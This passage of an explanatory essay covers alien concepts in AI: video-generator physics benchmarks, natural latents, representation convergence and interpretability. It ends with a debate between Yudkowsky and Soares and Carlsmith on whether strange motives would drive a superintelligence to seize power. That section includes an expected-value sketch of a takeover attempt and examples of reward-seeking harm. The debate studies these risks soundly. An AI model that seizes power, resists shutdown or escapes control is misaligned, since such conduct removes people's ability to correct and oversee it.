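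The studies with hidden rods found that babies go by motion and pay little attention to colour. Comparing the generators with babies isn't quite fair, because the generators had seen only coloured shapes and every red one was round, so colour was as good a guide as shape. But no training clip showed a square becoming a ball, and a network that had learned that objects keep their shape would have had a reason not to draw that change. The ranking also predicts what a generator will do in new cases, so it is better evidence of an unfamiliar way of modelling objects than any single odd picture.

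### Dominoes, ducks and the newest scores

Toy worlds are easy to score but very unlike the videos that commercial generators learn from. So for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 real experiments, each twice from three angles, making 396 videos. In one experiment, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of falling dominoes stops the chain. A generator receives either one frame or up to three seconds of video and must produce the next five seconds.

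The resulting benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and how closely the pixels match. To score where things move, for example, it divides the area in which both videos show motion by the area in which at least one does. A score of 100 means a generated video matches the real one as closely as a second real take would. The best generator in January 2025 scored 29.5, and a generator's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked. According to the project page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, generators tended to do better with fluids than with solid objects, although babies seem to start with solid objects.

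Generators improved quickly. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 kinds of task it had not been specifically trained to do. It could produce videos that correctly showed buoyancy, air resistance, reflections and the bending of light through glass. Given ten attempts at a small maze, it found a legal route 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. However, in Google's service a language model rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the video generator, and Wiedemer and colleagues think that some solutions, such as a completed sudoku, probably came from the language model. For the mazes, they found that a language model could not reliably produce a solution from the picture alone.

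Some early errors have largely gone. *WorldModelBench* (February 2025) chose which physical laws to test partly because generators so often broke them, with objects moving without a push, warping, floating or passing through each other. By November, *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) cited a Veo 3 video in which a basketball bouncing downstairs fell, kept its momentum and squashed on impact as it should. Extra fingers have become rare in pictures from the leading image generators. The right objects now nearly always appear, but they often still interact in the wrong way. On *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), which splits each prompt into questions about objects, actions and physics, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 on objects and 0.69 on physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68.

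In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 prompts in Physics-IQ were unclear and that 59 of the videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both problems and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. The table gives some scores on the corrected version. The top three come from *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, November 2026), and the others from *Physics-IQ Verified*.

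| System | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 with key moments planned by a language model (K2V) | 55.0 |
| FLUX 3 (large) | 51.1 |
| Odyssey 3 Pro | 50.0 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| Wan 2.2 alone | 32.2 |
| Sora 2, tested in April 2026 | 26.5 |

The best score has therefore risen from about 30 to 55 in less than two years, ignoring a change of scale. (The change may not matter much, since a run of Sora 2 from October 2025 scored 42.8 on the old scale and 40.6 on the new one.) But the scores also depend on things other than a grasp of physics. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Sora 2's score with the original prompts fell from 40.6 to 15.7. Clearer prompts raised it to 26.5, largely because they stopped the camera from moving. A moving camera is physically possible, but it prevents a fair comparison with real footage shot from a tripod. A generator also loses points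 for a physically possible outcome that differs from the one filmed.

### Expectations without pictures

A network can make predictions about objects without being able to draw them. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. One part of the network turns video into an abstract representation, and another predicts the representation of the hidden section rather than its pixels. This lets the network ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of every leaf.

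The researchers borrowed their test from studies of babies. They showed V-JEPA pairs of clips that were alike except that one contained something impossible, such as a ball that rolled behind a screen and never came out. They measured its "surprise" as the distance between the representation it predicted and the actual one, and counted it right if the impossible clip produced more surprise. V-JEPA scored 98 percent on IntPhys, a set of such pairs, where guessing would score 50. On two other sets it scored only 66 and 62 percent. A similar network that predicted pixels did barely better than an untrained one.

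V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. It was not reliably better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects block each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that it receives too few frames per second to follow a collision. On the IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, and both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. Versions trained on only about a week of video still beat chance. So a network can acquire some of a baby's expectations about objects from ordinary footage, with no built-in notion of an object, although this doesn't settle how babies acquire them.

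Newer work suggests that models trained to produce pixels can learn physics too, not only those that predict in an abstract space. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators backwards on real and impossible videos, from the finished clip to the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the network's activity on the way. From that activity, a probe could classify a single clip as physically possible or impossible. With the smallest version of Wan, it was right 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 71 percent for a version of V-JEPA's successor.

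The probe scored 50 percent, no better than chance, on the compressed video that goes into the generator. The distinction between possible and impossible events therefore arises inside the denoising network, even though nobody trained it to make that distinction and such generators break the same laws in the videos they produce. The result is weaker than V-JEPA's in one way, because Esmati and colleagues needed labelled examples to train their probes, whereas Garrido and colleagues used the network's own prediction errors. The probes show that the information is present, but not that the generator makes good use of it.

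### From the picture to the mind behind it

An error in a generated picture can have at least three causes. The training data may have included too few examples of the thing depicted. The network may represent the thing well but draw it badly, like a person who knows how many fingers people have but still can't draw a hand. Or the network's model of the world may differ from ours. Only the third cause would make the network alien in the sense that matters here, and it is the hardest to establish.

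O'Mahony and colleagues' system shows how much results can depend on the order in which frames are drawn. A language model predicts what should happen over the next five seconds and has an image editor draw the key moments one after another. Wan 2.2 then only fills in the motion between them. Wan's score rose from 32.2 to 55.0 without retraining. The researchers attribute the gain to the fact that a diffusion model works on all the frames of a clip together, whereas physical events depend on what came before. Where a ball ends up depends on what it hit on the way, and a model that generates the beginning and end together can easily get this wrong.

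The plan came from a different model, so the improvement doesn't prove that Wan represented the physics all along. Esmati and colleagues' probes suggest that a smaller generator from the same family represents some of it. But recognising that an event is impossible is easier than working out what would have happened instead.

Researchers can separate the causes of an error by changing one thing at a time. If more examples remove the error, the network probably had too little data. If a better drawing process removes it while the parameters stay the same, the fault was probably in the drawing process. A strange world model is the best explanation when the error survives both changes and follows a rule that predicts new errors. The generators' ranking of colour above shape, reported by Kang and colleagues, meets part of this test because it is systematic. Nobody knows whether it would survive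 if the generators had been trained on ordinary video, in which red things come in every shape.

Correct output is no more reliable as evidence of how a generator represents the physical world. Within their training range, Kang and colleagues' generators moved a ball almost exactly as a network that had learned the law of inertia would, and their failure to learn it showed only at unfamiliar speeds and sizes. A correct result may also come from the prompt's wording. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the question of whether a generator makes an apple fall because it models the scene or because the prompt mentioned falling. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that describe videos. Asked more than 3,300 numerical questions about videos, the models relied more on memorised facts about the world than on the footage.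 Such a model could give a sensible speed for a car without using the video.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture regularities that usually accompany physical behaviour, such as objects falling downwards, but don't enforce physical laws. This limits their use as simulators but hardly makes them alien. People caught balls long before anyone wrote down a law of motion, and most still couldn't state one. Human intuition works in roughly the same way, with an expectation that things fall but no equation behind it. A generator that turns a red square into a ball because the square is red, however, does not match human intuition.

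Human taste also makes the output look more familiar than the network may be. The training pictures are ones people chose to take and put online, and Stable Diffusion's developers fine-tuned it on images selected for being attractive. Film-makers' use of green screens may also explain why Veo 3 did better against a green background than a white one when Wiedemer and colleagues asked it to colour in each object in a scene.

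Training on human ratings also pushes generators towards videos that look right to people. *WorldModelBench* collected 67,000 human judgements of generated videos, trained a model to imitate them and used that model's scores to train a generator, which then made fewer visible mistakes. This is a sensible way to improve videos, but raters can only penalise errors they notice, so this training will remove floating mugs and sixth fingers long before it removes a slightly misplaced vanishing point. As generators improve, anyone looking for signs of an unfamiliar world model will have to measure things people don't check, or set up scenes that no one has had a reason to film.

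## Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

A video generator that turns a red square into a ball is classifying objects by colour, where a person would use shape, but it learned only from simple scenes of moving shapes. The first general AI will learn from a much richer world, and people disagree about how much closer that will bring its concepts to ours. If certain ways of dividing up the world work best for predicting it, any system that learns to predict it well should end up with something like "wheel", "dog" and "temperature". But if many divisions work equally well, an AI could settle on one that no person has thought of.

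### What matters at a distance

A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. A complete description would list where each one is and how fast it is going, yet hardly any of that detail affects a piston at the far end of the container. Each molecule collides with others billions of times a second, and every collision magnifies small differences in its path, so the details at one end soon can't be used to predict those at the other. But collisions preserve total energy and the number of molecules, which is why a few overall quantities, such as temperature and pressure, remain useful for prediction. An engineer from another planet who had no sense of heat would still need some equivalent of temperature to build a steam engine.

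John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suspects that the facts about a thing that matter far away from it usually fit into a short summary, and that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his research, gives the hypothesis's prediction about other minds as "many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions".

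Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into mathematics. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden quantities, called latents. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are well-separated chunks of a gas. Alice's latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

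redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0.

Mediation means that once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about one chunk by examining the other. H measures remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means you can work out Λ from either chunk alone. Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. You can measure it in any chunk, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in another.

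If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's contains it. Either chunk reveals the temperature, so the chunks have the temperature in common. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent, like Alice's, to meet the mediation condition, which means it must account for everything the chunks have in common. His latent must therefore contain the temperature, even if he has never thought of it as a separate quantity.

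Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this assurance. Bob could use a complete record of the first chunk as his latent, because once you know everything about X₁, looking at it again can't tell you any more about X₂. He could also use a complete record of the second. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's latent contains her concept only if she could recover it from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition.

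The theorem allows for some error. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about what Carol noted.

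### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information. Someone with a record of every molecule in a chunk of gas has the information needed to calculate its temperature, but might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect real systems to pick out that information. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are correlated, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the most that a system can learn regardless of which part it observes, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any particular observation. Both reasons are plausible and apply to neural networks as well as brains, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions and have not proved them.

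Natural latents don't always exist. The two parts have to share something that each one reveals almost completely, and must otherwise be nearly independent. The concept of a dog may come close to meeting these conditions. If you see the front half of a spaniel, you can predict a good deal about the back half, mostly because you know it is a spaniel. For a concept such as "fairness", it is much harder to say what the two parts would be, or why either one alone should reveal it. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split what they observe into X₁ and X₂. An AI with unfamiliar sensors, or one that chunks its input differently, might not make the same split.

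The requirement that they make the same predictions is strict, because even a small difference can give them very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier forum post, describes two observers of a communication line that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the line works and its output matches its input, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and puts out unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the million bits on the line. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks the two ends have nothing in common.

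A commenter on the post replied that this is how it should be, since Alice and Bob really believe they live in different worlds. One short paper about a decisive experiment can change how a whole field divides up its subject. That seems right, but it limits what we can conclude from the hypothesis about an AI that knows more than people do. If a few crucial facts can reorganise a mind's concepts, an AI that discovers them first may reorganise its concepts before we reorganise ours. The post does give a way to construct latents that stay closer together when predictions are close, but the guarantee gets weaker as the number of observed variables grows.

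Different minds should be more likely to share some concepts than others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on whether human concepts will survive in more advanced minds, distinguishes concepts for everyday objects from theoretical ones. People have replaced most of the physics of the ancient Greeks but still have much the same concept of a dog, perhaps because there is no better way to identify dogs than by the features people already use. According to the essay, a very capable AI will probably keep concepts like "dog", if it ever acquires them, and invent new ones in mathematics and fundamental physics. An AI also has a practical reason to keep some of the older concepts, since quantum mechanics is a slow way to work out where a cannonball will land.

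The essay also describes specialised concepts, which people invent for a particular activity. Without chess, nobody would look at a carved piece of wood and think of a "pawn". An AI that takes up activities nobody has tried will presumably invent specialised concepts of its own. The freight planner's groupings are probably of this kind, and a dispatcher would not arrive at them from the physics of a freight depot.

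### Comparing a network that sees with one that reads

Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts already converge in practice, based partly on comparisons between neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's view that people perceive only shadows of a deeper reality.

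A vision network and a language model are hard to compare directly because their activity consists of different lists of numbers. Huh and colleagues therefore used captioned pictures, giving each picture to the vision network and its caption to the language model. To score a picture of a heron, for example, you find the ten other pictures whose activity in the vision network is most similar to the heron's, then the ten other captions whose activity in the language model is most similar to that of the heron's caption. If the two lists share four of their ten items, the heron scores 0.4. The average over all the items is the networks' *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. With 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01.

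The nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are close together. Other measures, such as *centered kernel alignment*, compare the whole arrangement, including how similar the heron is to a cathedral or a bowl of soup. Both kinds of score were higher for more capable language models, which seemed to support the hypothesis.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of this rise was a side effect of network size. Larger networks describe each item with more numbers, in some cases 8,192 for each of only 1,024 items. With so many numbers and so few items, even two sets of random activity look alike by measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, one from each network. Comparing a 24-layer network with a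 32-layer one gives 768 pairs of layers that could match by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer lined up with their own captions, and calculated the best match again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that mismatched items would rarely exceed. Any score below the threshold counts as zero, and they rescale the rest:

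corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ).

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, while a perfect 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, the main whole-arrangement score correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic rise with size. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Distances differed between networks even among close neighbours. Two networks might both place the heron beside the egret, but one might represent the birds as nearly identical and the other as merely related. Larger video networks showed the same pattern when compared with language models.

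Gröger and colleagues call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They say it refines the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the gap between the two claims explicit by ranking kinds of agreement from weakest to strongest. The Platonic claim is about the strongest kind, but the evidence for it comes from overlap between neighbours, which is near the weak end.

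Even when networks agree about which things are neighbours, the reason may be unclear. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that some of the reported alignment reflects accidental correlations rather than a shared reality. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling deals with chance matches, but it can't remove patterns that people put into both the pictures and the captions. People choose what to photograph, and other people choose what to mention in the captions. A vision network and a language model may both put herons near egrets because the birds are alike, or because people treat them as alike. Either explanation makes familiar concepts more likely in an AI trained on human writing and pictures, but only the first gives much reason to expect them in an AI that learned from something else.

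### Agreement that leaves people out

Networks that share a concept with each other may not share it with people, and Pierucci and colleagues treat the two kinds of sharing as separate questions. In pictures that Ilyas and colleagues altered, for example, two networks could use the same faint patterns to tell cats from dogs, but people looking at the pictures did not notice the patterns.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a network that learned to arrange molecules on a map according to how they smell. The map also predicts how the smell receptors, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to the same molecules. This is better evidence of convergence than agreement between two networks trained on human captions could be. Most languages have few words for smells, so people might struggle to say what the directions on the map mean. But they can smell the difference between two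 molecules, so the map is less alien than Ilyas's patterns, which perhaps no one can tell apart by sight.

Training AI systems to work together could produce more concepts that machines share but people don't have. In experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite, networks that had to cooperate developed their own signals. As the networks came to rely on these signals, their internal representations grew more alike and gave more weight to the distinctions the signals made. Some of the codes worked almost perfectly but were hard for people to interpret. If a code only has to help machines coordinate, nothing in the training favours the distinctions a person would make.

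### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that many xeno-representations could exist, meaning representations for which people have no adequate concept. Any way of sorting a network's internal states into two groups is a possible distinction, and a set of states has far more possible sortings than members. If a network is idealised as having infinitely many states, it has more possible distinctions than there are finite descriptions, even counting every language and formula. This follows from a theorem Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century.

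Real networks have finitely many states, but the gap is still huge. Imagine a network with only 20 internal switches, each on or off. It has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states, and you can sort those into two groups in

2^1,048,576 ≈ 10^315,653

ways. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are only about 10^1,477 texts up to 1,000 characters long. Almost none of the possible distinctions could have a description that short.

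But almost all of these distinctions are arbitrary lists of states with nothing in common, which would be useless to a network. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this. They count something as a representation only if it tracks some regularity and affects what the network does, and they accept that mathematics can't show whether a trained network has any representations that people can't describe. The human brain also has more possible distinctions than descriptions, and nobody takes that as proof that people think mostly in concepts they can't express.

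The limit is even tighter for a real network, because its parameters and code are a finite description of every distinction it draws, so no such network could use a distinction that has no finite description. The more realistic worry is that the description takes billions of numbers and nobody can find a shorter one that makes sense. We can't use counting to work out how often this happens.

Some of the paper's examples have a similar weakness. One is the point halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. A network that represents both has such a point, although people have no word for it. As with the space between Wolfram's planes and cats, the point matters only if the network uses it. Pierucci and colleagues state this condition, but they have no measurements showing that any network uses such a point.

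### Finding what the labels allow

Researchers have found many representations in language models, and nearly all the ones they report are familiar, such as places, sentiment, grammatical number and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the puzzle attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked why nobody has seen any aliens if the universe is so large. Their explanation is that researchers have mostly looked for concepts people already have. If so, the familiar results are not good evidence that networks think in human concepts.

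To train a probe for "refusal", you need examples that someone has labelled as refusals. To find the pattern for a character trait, researchers describe the trait in words and compare texts that show it with texts that don't. Some methods need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features. But researchers commonly judge the result by how many features they can name, and they tend to count a feature that nobody can name as a failure of the method.

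This is a strong objection to treating the published features as a fair sample of what networks contain, and it fits the streetlight effect that Marks and colleagues warn about. But it weakens the evidence against xeno-representations without adding any evidence for them. The familiar features are real, and changing them changes what models do, so human concepts account for a good part of that behaviour, whatever else the networks contain.

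Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate. First, researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of inputs. Second, changing the structure must have specific, repeatable effects on what the network computes or does. An equally large change in a random direction should not have the same effects, since any large enough change will disturb a network's behaviour. The second test is needed because, in one study they cite, sparse autoencoder features matched something interpretable in the input but had little influence on the computation. Third, the available methods for interpreting the structure must give weak or conflicting results while the structure itself stays stable.

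They illustrate the idea with an imaginary feature. It responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a cadence that leads listeners to expect one chord but ends on another, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program that changes the result. A person can see that each case overturns an expectation. But if the feature ignored many other overturned expectations, "overturned expectation" would be only a rough translation, and the network might be tracking something more exact that we have no concept for.

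The first two tests are ordinary good practice, but the third will be hard to pass convincingly, partly because networks can store several features in overlapping patterns of activity. A pattern that mixed "legal exceptions" with "surprising chords" could be stable and influence behaviour, and researchers might be unable to name it, even though it combined only two human concepts. They would have to show that the pattern doesn't split into familiar parts.

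The third test also depends on how hard people have tried. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, whereas English has one, but an English speaker can quickly learn the difference. Someone may find the right description of a baffling feature next year, or coin a word for it. A failed search therefore shows that people lack a concept now. Showing that they couldn't acquire it takes a further argument, which Pierucci and colleagues don't attempt. All the xeno-representations in their paper are hypothetical, and no one has yet reported a structure that clearly passes all three tests.

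### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it may have concepts that people lack but could learn. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported that they had extracted such concepts from its network and taught some of them to four leading grandmasters. They looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another network could learn from example positions. The grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions. Afterwards they did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

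Four players is a very small sample, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the result counts against the idea that people can never learn a concept from an inhuman source, especially since AlphaZero's concepts were about as likely to be strange as any that people have studied.

The study couldn't show that people can learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the ones another network failed to learn. Chess also suits human learners because everyone agrees on the rules, each position fits on one board, and a player can try a move and see what happens. A concept for coordinating thousands of agents over several weeks would be much harder to illustrate with a few examples.

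The grandmasters learned the concepts mainly from positions and moves, without needing definitions, much as chess players have always picked up patterns they can't fully explain. A dispatcher who watched the freight planner for months might likewise get good at guessing which shipments it would group together before being able to say why. The planner's groupings would then be less alien in practice, even though they still couldn't be translated into words. A goal like the one the botanical garden's staff couldn't work out might also become predictable with practice, provided the staff saw enough examples before the orchids arrived.

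### Putting activity into words

People can't spend months learning each of the thousands of features in a large model, so researchers are trying to automate the work of translating them into words. A natural language autoencoder turns a pattern of activity into a description in ordinary language, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the quality of the reconstruction measures how much information the description preserves.

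This offers a way to look for concepts that people lack without deciding in advance what they are. If the translation always loses an important part of the model's activity, that part might be something language can't express. It might also be noise, or the description might be too short or badly written. Researchers would have to restore the missing part and check whether it changed what the model did.

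A description can also mislead people when the reconstruction made from it is accurate, because the part that writes the description and the part that reads it can learn to use words in ways that people don't. They might use "harbour" for something unrelated to ships, much as o3 used "watchers" for whatever might be scoring it.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies patterns of activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in a model's output. Researchers call the set of these patterns J-space. J-space covers only part of a model's internal activity, and the model is not set up to report the rest in words. It may still be possible for others to describe the rest, just as scientists can describe from the outside much of the mental work that people do but can't report, such as keeping their balance.

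If tools like these prove useful, much of what matters inside today's models probably fits into human language. But a tool that can answer only in English will describe every pattern in English, including patterns that English doesn't fit. For the freight planner, it might write "urgent shipments from the north", which sounds sensible and is right most of the time. The engineers could check this description by replacing the planner's activity with activity reconstructed from that sentence. If the trucks then took different routes, the sentence would have left out something the planner was using.

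## Would alien motives make a powerful AI unsafe?

If engineers misread one of the freight planner's groupings, some trucks will take a route nobody expected. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence, a much more powerful system, would have strange motives and that their mismatch with human aims would lead to human extinction. The first general AI may not be a superintelligence, but people could use it to build one.

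### From strange drives to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs the book's central argument roughly like this:

1. Anything like today's training methods will leave an AI with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce high-scoring behaviour in training.
2. What an AI with such drives would most like is a world that people would find basically worthless.
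3. A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and get what it most likes.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to them.

Strange drives can go unnoticed while an AI has few options. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human tastes, which might have looked like a concern for healthy meals until people could make Oreos. In AI Frontiers' summary of their book, an AI rewarded in training for getting people to express happiness might discover, once it had more power, that drugging them works best.

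A powerful AI with alien motives could be dangerous without hating anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he and Yudkowsky say they would love strange and alien minds, but they expect the superintelligence's favourite world to be worthless even to people who feel that way.

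### Why a small difference could matter

The second premise is easy to accept for a paperclip maker, but most AIs today seem far nicer than that. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI which acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice. Even an AI that really shared most human values might produce a terrible future. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky wrote of human values that "a single blow and all value shatters". He gave the example of an AI that cares about everything people care about except novelty, and so might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever.

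An AI that ignores one thing people value could do little harm when its power is limited and great harm when it has more, even if its values stay the same. Suppose a society has 90 units of resources, and the value of life there is the product of the amounts devoted to comfort, company and novelty. An even split gives 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000. Now suppose an AI in charge values only the product of comfort and company. If it can move just two units, it takes them from novelty and gives one to each of the others, which gives 31 × 31 × 28 = 26,908. People would hardly notice. If it can move everything, it chooses 45 × 45 × 0, and the value of life falls to zero.

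The example assumes that the values of the three goods are multiplied together. If they were added, the total would be 90 however the AI divided the resources, and its indifference to novelty would do no harm. So the fragility of value depends on how human values combine, which nobody has worked out. Carlsmith thinks the existing arguments are too vague, and notes that some value systems clearly aren't fragile. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering, for instance, has little to fear from a universe full of paperclips. He also notes that the standard reasoning seems to apply to differences between people. If tiny differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, your neighbour's ideal universe may be worthless to you.

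Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that things would go well for people even if a powerful AI spent a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts, and they accept that people could in principle build an AI that does what we mean, but they don't expect anyone to manage it in a hurry with current methods.

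They don't really expect the missing-novelty scenario either. Engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could presumably stop the AI from escaping before they had finished the job. Yudkowsky has said that the book relies less on fragility than his old essays did, because current methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. That makes the second premise easier to defend, since a big difference in values does damage with less optimisation, but the argument then depends more on the first premise, that the drives will be strange.

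### An AI that refuses

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives. For the sake of argument, he also accepts that a world optimised very hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would be roughly worthless. But he thinks this matters mainly if you are trying to build an AI fit to rule the universe. He would rather build one that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power. He wrote his essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and says he was speaking only for himself.

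A powerful AI would not have to want the same future as people do to be safe. For example, an AI that tends a botanical garden might want flowers to open on Tuesdays. Its favourite world might be a planet covered in greenhouses, with no room for people. But if it won't steal, resist being switched off or disobey the head gardener, it will get many flowers to open on Tuesdays without ever trying to bring that world about.

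Refusals like these are about actions rather than outcomes. An honest person won't lie today even to prevent herself from telling five lies tomorrow. She rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without looking for the most honest thing she could say. Carlsmith hopes an AI could treat seizing power the same way.

Sharing human goals would not prevent an AI from taking over. An AI that wanted exactly the right future, and could easily take over, would have a reason to do so, because it could then do more good than people would. The usual argument for expecting a takeover therefore applies to an AI with perfect long-term goals as well as to one with alien goals.

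Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that is never satisfied, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting more is not enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. Suppose success would be worth 10 points to it, failure would cost it 40, and it dislikes the attempt itself by 5. With a 99 percent chance of success, the attempt is worth

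0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 − 5 = 4.5,

so the AI goes ahead. With an 80 percent chance, it is worth 8 − 8 − 5 = −5, and the AI leaves things as they are. Its motives haven't changed, but people have made the attempt riskier.

Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly thinking of a superintelligence that could easily take over, while Carlsmith is mostly thinking of intermediate AIs that people could still restrict and use for research on making the next generation safe. To some extent they are discussing different machines, and Carlsmith's reply is more convincing for the first general AI than for what might come after it.

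According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book assumes, with hardly any argument, that any superintelligence built soon would have to be able to develop and pursue long-term goals. Carlsmith expects customers to want some AIs that pursue goals for years, but he sees little commercial demand for one that cares about the whole future of the universe. An AI might also work towards a distant goal only because someone told it to, and stop when asked.

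### Cats, honesty and schmonesty

Carlsmith compares an AI's refusals to the judgements of an image classifier. The AI has to pick out actions that fit a common-sense reading of its instructions, much as the classifier has to pick out pictures that contain cats. Tiny alterations to an image can cause a classifier to make mistakes that no person would make, yet classifiers work well enough on most new photographs to be useful. Similarly, an AI with a mix of strange drives might still reject the actions it should reject in nearly all the situations it actually meets.

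He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Such an AI wouldn't necessarily lie when a lie would bring it power. Two honest people may disagree about a far-fetched hypothetical, and you could still trust both of them with your money. The danger depends on whether schmonesty and honesty differ in the cases the AI will face, and whether the difference would be catastrophic or merely odd.

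Recognising a cat is easier for a network than producing the most catlike picture possible. The second task pushes the network's concept of a cat to an extreme, where small errors matter most. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats. Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Carlsmith says that nobody has yet given a good argument that corrigibility is fragile, to match the argument that value is fragile.

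Carlsmith seems right that the book's argument has a gap, because an AI that does strange things in some situations won't necessarily seize power in the situations that matter. But the comparison with image classifiers makes the gap look wider than it is. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand is good enough for sorting holiday pictures, but an AI that could destroy the world would have to be far more reliable, as Carlsmith himself says.

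Another difference came up when Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025, by which time he had joined Anthropic. A member of the audience pointed out that an ordinary image classifier doesn't search for anything, whereas a powerful AI might search through a great many plans. Suppose an AI looks for the most profitable business plan, and 1,000 of the plans it considers involve fraud and would make more money than any honest one. If its refusals catch 99.9 percent of the fraudulent plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

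1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

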